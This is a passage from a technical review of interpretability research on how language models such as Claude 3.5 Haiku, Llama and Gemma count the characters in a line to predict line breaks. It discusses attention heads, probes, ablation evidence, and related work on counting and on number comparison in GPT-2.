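Several attention heads each make a coarse estimate of the whole character count, rather than counting one stretch of the line, and write that estimate as a vector. The residual stream adds these vectors together, and their sum represents the character count.

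To read a count from a vector, the researchers take its dot product with each of the 150 count probes and choose the probe with the highest value. If $p_c$ is the probe for a count of $c$, and $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the outputs of two heads, then

$$p_c \cdot (h_A + h_B) = p_c \cdot h_A + p_c \cdot h_B.$$

So for each possible count, the sum combines how strongly the two heads favour or oppose it. The estimates themselves do not add up.

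In an invented example, the current token is 12 tokens into a line. Head A has a short attention sink on the newline and no longer attends to it, so its output shifts the estimate away from low character counts. Head B is still attending to the newline because its sink is longer, and its output shifts the estimate away from high counts.

| Possible count | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
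| 10 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 90 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

Head A gives the same output for 50, 70 and 90, and head B gives the same output for 10, 30 and 50, but the sum of their outputs has a single peak at 50. Adding a second copy of head A changes the sums at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 to −3, 1, 3, 1 and 0, so the peak stays at 50. If the heads were counting separate stretches, the second copy would increase the total count.

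Gurnee and colleagues compare each head's computation to a classification, which is consistent with this account. Each layer-0 head's output lies close to a straight line when plotted along the first three principal components of the count probes, for the same reason that a boundary head's does. But the heads shift their attention away from the newline at different points in the line of text, and they write in different directions. Early in the line of text, the change in output comes mainly from heads with short sinks, and later it comes mainly from heads with longer ones. The sum of the outputs therefore changes direction as the character count grows, and it traces a curve.

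A counting head shifts its attention away from the newline once per line, whereas a boundary head's attention to the newline rises to a peak and then falls. A counting head therefore rarely gives the same output at two well-separated counts with different outputs in between. However, its output stays nearly constant over long ranges of counts before and after the shift, so other heads have to distinguish the counts within those ranges.

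### What layer 1 adds

The summed outputs of five layer-0 heads predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the $R^2$ to 0.97. In both cases, the predicted count is the one whose probe has the highest dot product with the summed outputs.

Raising $R^2$ from 0.93 to 0.97 cuts the typical error by about a third. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the error would fall from about 11 characters to about 7.5. Errors in rewrapped text should be smaller, because every line contains low counts but only wide lines contain high ones. Neither level of precision would be enough for the aluminum prompt. The linear regression after layer 1 reached 0.985, but that figure is not directly comparable because the regression was fitted to the task and could use everything in the residual stream.

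Layer-1 heads respond to token length much as layer-0 heads do, but they can also read the count estimates that layer 0 wrote at earlier tokens. The researchers showed this by passing the layer-0 count probes through the OV maps of layer-1 heads and comparing the results with the layer-1 count probes. A head that averages vectors from a curve can produce a curved output, and the outputs of the layer-1 heads are more curved than those of layer 0.

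It is less clear how this sharpens the estimate. Averaging the estimates at neighbouring tokens would help only if their errors differed. In the worked example, the simplified L0H1 is 10 characters too low at every token from "number" to "called", so averaging would leave the error unchanged. A layer-1 head could do better by attending from "called" back to "number", where heads with shorter sinks have already measured some of the early words. The published analysis shows that the layer-1 heads use the first estimate, and the researchers say that these repeated computations appear to sharpen it, but they don't trace how an error is corrected through individual tokens.

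### Evidence from weights, outputs and ablation

Most of the evidence for this account comes from observing the heads rather than removing them. One part of it uses weights. For each head, the researchers multiplied the average embedding $\bar{e}_\ell$ of tokens with $\ell$ characters by the OV map, then took the dot product with each count probe:

$$M_{c,\ell} = p_c \cdot \left(W_O W_V\, \bar{e}_\ell\right).$$

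A positive value means that attending to a token of length $\ell$ shifts the head's output towards a count of $c$. In the four heads shown, the response changes sign at a token length of around 4, as expected if each head corrects for tokens longer or shorter than usual. This test does not depend on any particular prompt.

The rest of the evidence uses activations. The researchers measured each head's average attention to the newline as a function of the number of tokens since it, and plotted the heads' outputs against the count probes on prompts with three different line widths. The two $R^2$ values also come from projected outputs. All of this shows fairly well what the heads write, but not how much Haiku depends on any one of them, since other heads or the MLPs might supply similar information.

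Gurnee and colleagues ablated and patched the count subspace, which showed that Haiku uses the information there, but not which heads it relies on. They did not publish an ablation of any counting head, alone or together with the others.

The distinction matters because a model can evidently hold a readable count and still not use it properly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) later asked seven open-weight chat models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. When a model gave the wrong number, a linear probe could still recover the right number from its residual stream in 85–96% of cases, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. The subspace experiments make such a failure unlikely for Haiku's count as a whole, but they don't rule it out for one head's share of the count.

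An ablation could test this account. If L0H1 mainly covers the range from about 16 to 40 characters, replacing its output with an average should reduce the count's accuracy most in that range and much less at 100 characters. If accuracy fell by a similar amount across the whole line, that would suggest that the heads do not divide up the line as described.

### How earlier lines determine the line width

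Haiku seems to measure finished lines in much the same way, by counting the characters between one newline and the next, but it uses a partly different set of heads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the heads differ because one that treats the previous newline as an attention sink would have to work differently when the current token is also a newline.

How Haiku combines the lengths of earlier lines is unresolved. Gurnee and colleagues say it may use the length of the longest line so far or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. For the aluminum prompt, whose finished lines have 49 and 47 characters, the first method gives 49. An average that weighted both lines equally would give 48.

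The two rules differ much more after an unusually long line. Suppose a document wraps at 50 characters but contains one line of 80, perhaps because of a long web address. Under the first rule, Haiku's estimate of the line width would rise to 80 and stay there. Under a moving average that gives half the weight to the newest line, the estimate would jump to 65, then fall to 57.5 after one more line of 50 and 53.8 after another. One could tell the rules apart by measuring where Haiku predicts newlines after such a line.

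*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) supports the idea that a delimiter stores the length of the text before it. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen gave another model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompts containing random strings of equal length, each enclosed in backticks. After two complete strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, they replaced the activations at the two closing backticks with those from a prompt whose strings had only 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length, almost as accurately as if the first two strings had been that short.

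This is stronger evidence about where a model stores a length than any published for Haiku's line width. It doesn't show how the model combines different lengths, because the earlier strings in each prompt were equally long, so the longest, latest and average lengths were all the same.

Dunefsky and colleagues also found three heads in layer 18 that read this stored length and track how much of the string remains. Their queries and keys lie on similar curves, which line up at or near the point where the current position equals the stored length, with the same ringing as in Haiku. The researchers selected these heads by the size of their outputs in a related task, writing a sentence of a given length. They did not ablate the heads.

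### How other models count items in a list

Counting the items in a list looks like a similar problem, and researchers have tested it with more direct interventions. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025), Hasani, Izadi and colleagues studied it mainly in Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the model lists such as "apple, apple, apple" and found that each item's activations contain its position in the list. When they set the activations of the last item to zero, the probability of the correct total fell by 0.95 on average.

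They then tested whether the model adds up all the items at the end or keeps a running count. They took the activations of the last $k$ items in one list and put them in place of the first $k$ items in another. If the model added up the items afresh, the answer should still be the length of the second list. If it continued from the latest count, the answer should be

$$N_{\text{source}} + N_{\text{target}} - k.$$

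For example, with a source list of 6 items, a target list of 5 and $k = 2$, a fresh count gives 5 and a continued one gives 9. The researchers scored how far the intervention moved probability from the original answer to the continued count, where 1 means a complete switch. When the question came before the list, the average score was 0.23 for one transplanted item, 0.90 for two and 0.71 for three. When the question came after the list, the average never exceeded 0.16. The evidence for a running count is therefore good when the prompt asks for a count before giving the list, but weak otherwise.

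This differs from Haiku's method, in which a layer-0 counting head has no earlier count to continue from. At each token it makes a new estimate from the newline and the recent token lengths. Only in layer 1 can a head use estimates made at previous tokens. Hasani and colleagues also found that Qwen needs more layers to represent larger counts, with the numbers from 1 to 9 emerging between about layer 5 and layer 16. Haiku has a rough count of up to 150 characters after a single layer. The comparison is not entirely fair, because a list count has to be exact, while a character count off by 5 is often still useful.

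Hasani and colleagues patched whole tokens rather than individual heads, and say nobody has yet found the complete circuit. *Counting Circuits* (2026) patches individual heads in a vision-language model that counts dots in images. Using 100 pairs of synthetic images, the researchers replaced each head's output in turn and measured the effect on the answer. Of the 784 heads, 43 met their threshold for importance. This suggests that many heads take part in counting in that model too. But patching heads one at a time does not show whether their outputs add up to a count, and some of the 43 may only find the dots or pass on the answer.

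*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) ablates groups of heads that look up the next item in the prompt, in Qwen and Gemma models that count by writing out each item before giving a total. Removing these heads raised the rate of failure to find the next item by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 6.7 for random heads from the same layers. Failures on the final total rose by 100 points in both models, but removing random heads also raised them by 36.7 and 56.7, so the total seems to be sensitive to many kinds of damage. The result for the next item is more specific to the chosen heads and shows that they fetch the things to be counted. Testing whether several heads also add up the total, as they do in Haiku, would need a different experiment.

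## What the same heads do with inserted delimiters and ordinary text

Most of the evidence about Haiku's line-breaking heads comes from clean prose wrapped at a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues also studied the length-measuring heads on other kinds of text, and used the results to predict a way to disrupt a line break. Luger and colleagues later examined one of the line-width heads on ordinary text and found that it also has two functions unrelated to line breaking.

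### A delimiter from git diffs

On wrapped prose, some early heads attend from each newline to the one before it, which helps Haiku measure the line that just ended. In a wider sample of text, Gurnee and colleagues found that such heads sometimes attended from a newline to the string "@@" instead. This string is common in git diffs, which list the differences between two versions of a file. A pair of "@@" marks encloses the line numbers of a changed passage, and code from the file can follow on the same line. The researchers point out that in that case the newline may be the wrong place to start counting.

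In the aluminum prompt, "@@" has no such meaning. If the heads treat it as a starting point anyway, inserting it should give Haiku a wrong length and disturb its newline prediction. When the researchers inserted it without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline, and the newline prediction, originally 0.79, was no longer secure. This is a success for their account because they had found "@@" by studying the heads rather than by trying strings until one worked, although the result comes from a single prompt.

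The error that the insertion causes is less obvious, but the published attention pattern suggests an error in the line width, because it is for a head that attends from one newline to another. Suppose that "@@" ended 20 characters into a finished line of 49. A head that counted from there would measure a width of 29 characters, so at "called", where the count is 42, the line would already seem 13 characters too long. This might make a newline more likely, but boundary heads respond most strongly at particular distances from the end of the line, so they might respond weakly to such an unusual combination. If "@@" were on the last line instead, and the character count restarted there, Haiku would overestimate the space left.

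Either way, the insertion disturbs a quantity that the boundary heads compare. It doesn't test whether they compare it by rotation.

### The trial of 180 strings

Any nonsense in the middle of a sentence might disturb a prediction, so the researchers tried 180 two-character strings at the same two positions in the prompt. Half repeated one character, like "@@". Most strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely prediction. Strings that repeated a character did not differ clearly from the rest.

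The few strong disruptors were "@@", ">>", "}}", "||", ";|", a pair of backticks, and a backtick followed by a comma. Most of these look like code or delimiters, which fits the idea that the heads respond to marks that signal the start of a new stretch of text. Backticks also enclosed the strings in Dunefsky and colleagues' experiment, where Llama stored each string's length at its closing backtick.

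Gurnee and colleagues report that the strings that changed the newline's probability more also tended to draw more of the heads' attention away. Their account predicts this correlation, but it is weaker evidence than a direct intervention on the heads would be. For example, a string such as "}}" may make the passage look like source code, where lines end for different reasons. It could then attract the heads' attention and separately make the newline less likely.

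The researchers could distinguish these explanations by leaving "@@" in the prompt, blocking the heads' attention to it, and returning that attention to the previous newline. The newline's probability should then return to about 0.79 if the distraction causes the failure, but stay low if the resemblance to code does. They could also use their line-width probes to check whether the width stored at the newline has changed. They report neither test, though they did replace the stored vectors directly for the character count.

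### Asking Haiku which text is shorter

The researchers also asked Haiku explicitly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Inserting "@@" into one of them changed Haiku's answer, regardless of the order of the options. However, when the text after "@@" was longer than the other option, Haiku chose the other option as shorter.

Suppose one option has 40 characters and the other has 30. If "@@" ends 25 characters into the longer option, only 15 characters follow it, and a count that starts there would make that option seem shorter. If "@@" ends after 5 characters, 35 follow it, and the 30-character option should still seem shorter. General confusion probably wouldn't depend on the length of the remaining text in this way, so the comparisons are better evidence that Haiku restarts its count at "@@" than the aluminum prompt is. They don't identify the heads responsible, though, and Haiku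 may use other heads to answer an explicit question.

Gurnee and colleagues call these effects "visual illusions", after drawings such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter. They don't claim a direct analogy with human vision.

### Three behaviours in one line-width head

HeadVis, an interactive tool that Anthropic published in May 2026, shows what an attention head does across a broad sample of text. Its users can browse attention patterns and run QK attributions on any pair of tokens. Luger and colleagues applied it to one of Haiku's line-width heads, an early head that measures lines with help from counting heads in the layer before. They found three behaviours:

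| The head attends from | To | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A newline | An earlier newline | The ends of two wrapped lines |
| The last three digits of a year | The "1" before them | "776" to "1" in 1776 |
| A later piece of a long word | An earlier piece | "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability" |

The last two occur because Haiku's tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens and many long words into several. Together, the three behaviours account for most of the examples the researchers examined.

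Tokens that look different to a reader may produce similar activations, so the researchers checked whether the head's activations differ between the behaviours. They took the pairs of tokens that produced the head's largest outputs, collected the queries, keys and outputs for those pairs, and ran a principal component analysis on each set. In all three sets, the behaviours formed distinct clusters within the first few components. The researchers had labelled the points using simple rules about the tokens, independently of the analysis.

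The same analysis does not always produce such clusters. It gave one continuous cloud for a later head, known from earlier work for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. None of that head's strongest examples on ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to have a single, broader function of finding and copying whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat.

Luger and colleagues use principal component analysis to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Differences that account for much of the variance may have no effect on attention, and behaviours that overlap in the leading components may be separate in others. The sample also contains only large outputs, so the analysis could miss behaviours that produce small ones. A more direct test would construct three heads, one for each behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output.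 The researchers propose this test but have not run it.

### An unexplained limit at 1986

When the researchers kept the prompt fixed and changed only the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. QK attributions for individual years had suggested a simple rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999, because they paired a key feature for the token "1" with a query feature for the three digits after it. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed the limit, and the researchers don't explain why the last 13 years are different.

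A rule inferred from QK attributions on several examples may therefore fail on others. The grid of probes for a boundary head avoids this problem for the comparison, but it cannot show what else the head does.

Another head in the HeadVis study has a mechanism that is clear in controlled prompts but hard to recognise in ordinary text. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any other city. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's QK map, and with the averages across countries and cities subtracted, the similarity is −0.47, while for cities elsewhere it is close to zero. Like a boundary head's QK map, this one changes which vectors match, but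 it reverses a match instead of shifting it by an offset.

On ordinary text, many of this head's examples did not clearly fit the pattern, and some were not about places. Luger and colleagues think they isolated only part of what the head does with places. The same could be true of the boundary heads, which the researchers know mainly from rewrapped prose. None of the four heads in the HeadVis case studies is a boundary head.

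### What ablating such a head would damage

Ablating the line-width head would remove all three of its behaviours. Haiku might then break lines in the wrong places, but it might also make worse predictions after years and long words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a survey of such experiments, explains that ablating a head with several functions can show that it matters without showing what it does.

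Averaging the loss over all tokens would hide the difference. Suppose that newlines make up 2% of tokens and the later pieces of long words 10%. If ablating the head raised the loss by 1.0 on newlines and by 0.2 on word pieces, each group would add 0.02 to the average. The head would seem equally important for both, although the loss rose five times as much on each newline. Gurnee and colleagues measured the loss on newlines separately when they ablated subspaces, but one would also have to separate years and word pieces from the other tokens.

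This head's three behaviours start from different tokens, so a narrower ablation may be possible. Replacing its output only at newlines would remove its contribution to measuring lines and leave its output at years and word pieces unchanged. This would not work for a head that has two unrelated functions at the same token.

In that case, one could try dividing the head. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) splits a head's query, key and value weights into singular vectors, which are separate directions that the head reads, and labels each one automatically. In one head that earlier methods might have labelled a "Halloween head", some of these directions concern the location of a position. The labels are only suggestions about what the directions do, but researchers could use them to choose which parts of a head to ablate separately.

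Researchers can now look for similar cases in models with public weights. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced HeadVis pages for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

### Why line breaking does not count as attention superposition

A component that does several unrelated jobs is called polysemantic. In an MLP, a polysemantic neuron implies superposition. The neuron varies only how much it writes along one direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. An attention head can write along many directions, so the line-width head could write line length along some and information about a year along others. Later layers could then distinguish the two from this head's output alone. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether the head does this or relies on other heads as well.

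Attention superposition means that a behaviour is spread over several heads and becomes clear only when one looks at them together. Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens, but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model.

The researchers exclude line breaking as a candidate because each head is interpretable on its own, even though the boundary heads and the counting heads both work in groups. For example, one can describe when a boundary head attends to the newline without mentioning the other heads.

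This criterion depends partly on the tools available. Before Gurnee and colleagues had separate probes for count and width, a boundary head would have been hard to describe, and its behaviour might have looked like superposition. The lack of confirmed examples may therefore partly reflect how researchers choose heads to study. Luger and colleagues also describe a form of superposition that researchers would miss if they looked only at each head's largest outputs. In this form, a behaviour is hidden in the weak responses of many heads that each seem interpretable from their strong ones.

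Some evidence from a much smaller model suggests that single heads can be the wrong unit of analysis. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that each read one direction and write another. Their method looks for parts such that only a few matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output much.

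In the attention layers, these parts typically span several heads. One behaviour that Bushnaq and colleagues analyse this way is detecting "it" followed by a verb such as "is". This is a promising place to look for attention superposition, but meeting Luger and colleagues' definition would also require showing that the individual heads in the smaller model are hard to interpret alone.

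## Line counting in open-weight models and in a small trained transformer

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's boundary heads, but they can check whether open-weight models break lines correctly and keep a similar character count. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky checked both in models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They wrapped 1,000 web documents without newlines at 150 characters, which gave at least 10 lines per document.

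### Which models predict the newlines

Wherever the wrapped text had a newline, the researchers checked whether each model's most likely next token contained one. Gemma-2-9B predicted 77.9% of these newlines correctly, Pythia-410m 63.8%, and Qwen3-8B 62.5%, but GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, predicted only 19.7%.

GPT-2-XL has more than three times as many parameters as Pythia-410m, so size alone doesn't explain the results. Size does seem to matter within a family, because the smaller Pythia-160m got only 36.1%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the families differ because of their training data and how much formatted text it contains. That is plausible, but the families also have different tokenizers and architectures, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

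The accuracy figures cover only the places where a newline belongs, so they don't show how often the models break lines too early.

### How well the count can be read

For seven of the models, the researchers trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last newline. At the layer where the probe worked best, they averaged the activations for each character count and ran a principal component analysis on the averages.

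| Model | Best layer | $R^2$ of the probe | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

All of these probes are much less accurate than the Haiku probe, which reached 0.985 after layer 1. If the counts were spread evenly over 150 characters, the typical error would be about 16 characters for Gemma-2-9B, 35 for GPT-2 and 5 for Haiku.

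The best layer is also later than in Haiku, where the count is already readable after the first two layers. This contrast is not entirely clear, because a probe can do fairly well in an early layer and still do best several layers later.

In most of these models, three components capture about as much of the variance as six do in Haiku. The first three components usually show a clean helix, and the next three are less regular. A curve in fewer dimensions separates nearby counts less sharply, which would be consistent with the weaker probe results. But Haiku's averages came from text wrapped at many widths, while the averages for these models came from text wrapped at a single width, so the numbers of dimensions are not directly comparable.

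A probe can read the count well from a model that predicts newlines poorly. The probe for Pythia-160m is much better than the one for Gemma-3-4B, but Pythia-160m misses most newlines, and every Gemma 3 model in the study got at least 63.9% right. Sinii and Balagansky describe their probing as correlational, and they did not remove or replace the count to see whether the predictions changed.

The probes also cannot distinguish the character count from the number of characters remaining, because every line is 150 characters wide and the characters remaining are always 150 minus the count. The $R^2$ would be the same if the model represented only one or only the other. In Haiku, the features for characters remaining appear later than those for the count, so some of the late peaks in the open models could reflect characters remaining instead of the count. Text wrapped at several widths, as in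 the Haiku study, would separate the two.

The sparse features look more like Haiku's. Using public feature dictionaries for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, the researchers selected the features whose average activity varied most with the count. Many of these features are active over only part of the line. One in Llama peaks at about 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B at about 69, and the peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line. Rebuilding the Llama and Gemma averages from the selected features gave nearly the same curves as the originals. The features' automatic text descriptions often didn't mention position, so a search of those descriptions could easily have missed them.

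### Why a period of 155 characters is weak evidence

Sinii and Balagansky also measured how the curve turns in the plane of its first two components. They computed each count's angle around the origin, fitted a straight line to the angles, and calculated how many characters a full turn would take. The result was 154.7 characters for Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 for Qwen3-8B and 155.1 for Gemma-2-9B.

Three separately trained models have the same period, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The obvious common factor is the experiment, which used counts from 0 to 149 for all three. The researchers note that the period matches the length of their lines.

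A smooth curve can produce such a period without containing a circle, which is a version of the objection to principal component analysis raised against Haiku's curve. When data change smoothly between two ends, the first two components are often close to half a wave and a full wave across the range. For a count $v$ in a range of $N$ characters, take

$$x = \cos\frac{\pi v}{N}, \qquad y = \cos\frac{2\pi v}{N} = 2x^2 - 1.$$

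This is a parabola, which never closes into a loop, but its angle around the origin still changes by 270 degrees from one end to the other. Fitting a straight line to that angle gives a period of about $1.13N$, or 170 characters when $N = 150$.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| Average turn per character | 1.94° | 1.80° |
| Turn per character from the fitted line | 2.33° | 2.12° |
| $R^2$ of the fitted line | 0.983 | 0.987 |
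| Period | 155 characters | 170 characters |

On a circle with evenly spaced counts, the first two rows would be equal. In Llama, as on the parabola, the fitted turn is about a fifth larger than the average turn, because the angle changes faster in the middle of the range than at the ends. Llama's curve turns through only about 289 degrees in total, so it does not complete a circle either. A fitted period and a high $R^2$ are therefore poor evidence for a helix, although these results do not prove that the helix is an artefact.

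If Llama's count repeated every 155 characters in this plane, the curve should start a second turn on lines longer than that. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, extended the range to 300 characters and found no second turn in the three dimensions they used. An ideal helix with a period of 155 accounted for 69% of the variance between 20 and 150 characters, but only 18% between 20 and 300.

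Those three dimensions were chosen using lines of 150 characters, so larger counts may vary along other directions. One could repeat the principal component analysis on lines of 300 characters. If the fitted period doubled to about 310, the period would clearly depend on the range of the data.

### Removing the count from Llama

Todd and colleagues also ran the causal test that the earlier study lacked, using Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how many characters too early the model breaks a line, allowing for the length of the next word. On lines of 150 characters, removing the three leading components of the average activations for each count at layer 5 raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. Removing three random directions had almost no effect.

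This is good evidence that Llama uses something in those three dimensions to place newlines. But the random baseline is rather easy to beat. Llama's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so three random directions usually contain very little of the activation, whereas the leading components of any set of averages may contain a lot. Three high-variance directions unrelated to the count would be a stricter control. It would also help to know whether the ablation damages predictions of ordinary words, as Gurnee and colleagues checked for Haiku.

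In the paper's main experiment, Todd and colleagues added a small set of trainable weights, called a low-rank adapter, to layers 0 to 5 and left the original weights unchanged. They trained one adapter to predict the next token in wrapped text. They trained another to move the average activation for each count at layer 5 towards its place on an ideal helix, with no feedback on the model's predictions. Over widths from 1 to 300, the error fell from 13.5 characters to 4.6 with the first adapter and to 7.3 with the second.

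So making the count representation cleaner improves line breaking, even when the training ignores line breaking. The helix seems to contribute little to this improvement. An adapter trained only to make a linear probe read the correct count, a target with no curve in it, reduced the error by 5.6 characters, to 7.9. Training with the helix reduced it by 6.2 characters. Even an ideal helix placed in three random dimensions reduced the error to 10.6.

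Some of the improvement must also come from changes outside the three dimensions that the researchers trained. When they copied only the helix coordinates from the trained model into the original one, the error fell only slightly, from 13.5 to 12.9.

Another result makes the helix harder to interpret. The researchers defined its three dimensions with probes for the count and for a sine and cosine of the count, not with the three principal components. Removing the probe dimensions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, so Llama seems to rely mainly on directions other than the ones from which a probe can read the count. This is a known weakness of probes, and here it affects the dimensions in which the helix fits best.

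The line-breaking experiments show that a count matters in Llama, as it does in Haiku. They do not examine attention heads, so they do not show how Llama compares the count with the line width.

### A transformer trained on one line width

Studies of finished models cannot show when the count curve forms or when it becomes useful. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (ICML 2026), Chaudhari followed a small transformer as it learned to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a fixed line width.

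The model went through a phase change, a fairly sudden shift in which it began to predict line breaks accurately. At the same time, a one-dimensional curve emerged, with the character counts arranged along it in order.

Chaudhari ablated the count subspace at different points in training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, ablating the subspace raised the loss more and more and made the model less likely to predict a newline. This is more informative than a single ablation at the end of training because it links the subspace's usefulness to the curve's formation. If the ablation simply damaged the network, we would expect it to do some harm from the start.

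The phase change also showed signs of an escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat but slopes downward in a few directions. Training can stay near such a point for a long time before the loss falls. During the change, the updates to the attention weights were low-rank, meaning they changed the weights along only a few directions, and for a while the loss curved downward along one direction.

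Smaller initial weights delayed the change, as a simple model of a saddle would predict. If the distance from the saddle along the downward direction starts at $\alpha$ and grows at a rate $\lambda$, then

$$z(t) = \alpha e^{\lambda t}, \qquad t_{\text{escape}} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where escape means that $z$ reaches 1. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the time. A real network is much more complicated, but the formula shows why a model can seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve quickly.

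The fixed line width makes the experiment easier to control, but it also removes the problem that boundary heads solve. If every line has a width of $W$, the model can learn $W$ once and store it in its weights. It then needs to break the line when

$$\text{count} + \text{length of next word} > W.$$

Both quantities on the left can be present at the current token, so the model doesn't need to retrieve a width from an earlier newline and compare it with the count, and a boundary head would serve no obvious purpose. The study supports the idea that a count curve forms because it helps with line breaking, but it cannot show how a head learns to slide one curve along another.

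Training the same kind of transformer on documents with different widths would make the comparison necessary. This could show whether boundary heads appear and, if so, whether they appear with the count curve or only after it.

### The missing boundary heads

As of October 2026, no published work appears to identify a boundary head for line breaking in an open-weight model. Anthropic has shared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, but no published analysis seems to have traced one of these graphs to such a head. A graph would only be a starting point, because it leaves out how the head makes the comparison.

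The closest result is a set of three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a string remains. Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads. When the model writes a sentence of a given length, the output of one head peaks fairly early, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Together they cover the sentence much as Haiku's boundary heads cover the end of a line.

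With repeated strings of 5 to 49 characters, two of the three heads match the current position to an equal stored length. The third matches it to a somewhat longer one, so only that head shows a clear offset like those in Haiku. All three heads use the same keys, because Llama shares one set of keys among eight heads, so any difference in their offsets must come from their query weights.

This is encouraging evidence that the mechanism exists outside Haiku, but it falls short of a replication. Dunefsky and colleagues compared the heads' queries and keys with each other but did not report how well the two curves already matched in the residual stream, so it is unclear how much of the alignment comes from the heads' weights. A head that matches equal values may not need to slide one curve along the other. Two of the three researchers, Gurnee and Ameisen, also worked on the Haiku study, so the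 result is not fully independent.

The researchers looked for these heads' activity in ordinary text by turning the heads' outputs into probes for the distance to the end of a sentence. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from a large public text collection and on 5,000 chat conversations. The probes responded near the ends of table cells of equal width, tweets quoted in news articles and cryptographic hashes. The published examples don't include wrapped prose, but the researchers picked them by hand, so this is only weak evidence that the probes don't respond to it. Running the model on rewrapped prose would show directly whether the countdown heads attend to the previous newline as a line fills up.

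These heads may be easier to find in smaller models. Luger and colleagues published HeadVis pages for every attention head in Gemma 3 1B, which belongs to a family that predicts line breaks fairly well. The public release does not let users enter their own text or rank all heads by attention between two chosen tokens, both of which would help the search. Anyone with the model's weights could add these functions, or could train probes for count and width and pass them through each head's QK map.

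The age of the models also limits how far the findings apply. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and Gemma 3 and Qwen3 from 2025. Luger and colleagues were still using Claude 3.5 Haiku for their case studies in May 2026. There seems to be no published study of line counting in a model released in 2026, so it is unknown whether current models still count characters this way.

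## Comparing two written numbers in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5

Haiku has to work out the character count and the line width before it can compare them. In other tasks, the text contains the numbers to compare. Researchers have traced such comparisons in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 and found that, in both models, attention heads copy a number to a later position, where MLP neurons do the comparing.

### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2

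In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Across 10,000 sentences with different nouns and years, the model gave valid endings an average of 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

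The researchers used path patching, which replaces a component's output only along chosen routes through the network, to look for the responsible components. The replacement outputs came from the same sentences with the start year's last two digits changed to 01. If the original start year ended in 32, a component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 would instead raise the probability of years after 01, so the model would give more probability to invalid years.

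The researchers first patched each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs along its direct route to the output. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 mattered most, along with one head in layer 9. An MLP has no direct access to earlier tokens, so other components had to supply the start year. The researchers then patched routes that pass through these MLPs and found several heads in layers 5 to 9 that supply it.

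At the last position of the sentence, these heads attend to the start year. When the researchers translated the heads' outputs into scores for each token in the vocabulary, the start year got the highest score. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 convert this peak into higher scores for all later years. The layer 11 MLP raises the scores of roughly the next 50 years, which rules out implausibly long wars. The layer 8 MLP affects the output mainly through the other three MLPs. Patching its direct route to the output lowered performance by 14%, compared with 39% for its routes through later MLPs.

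To test the whole circuit, the researchers gave the true start year only to the routes they had identified and the 01 version to everything else. Valid endings still got 72.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones, almost nine-tenths of the original difference. When the researchers swapped the two inputs, invalid endings got 36.6 points more probability than valid ones. This is strong evidence that the circuit accounts for most of GPT-2's performance on these sentences.

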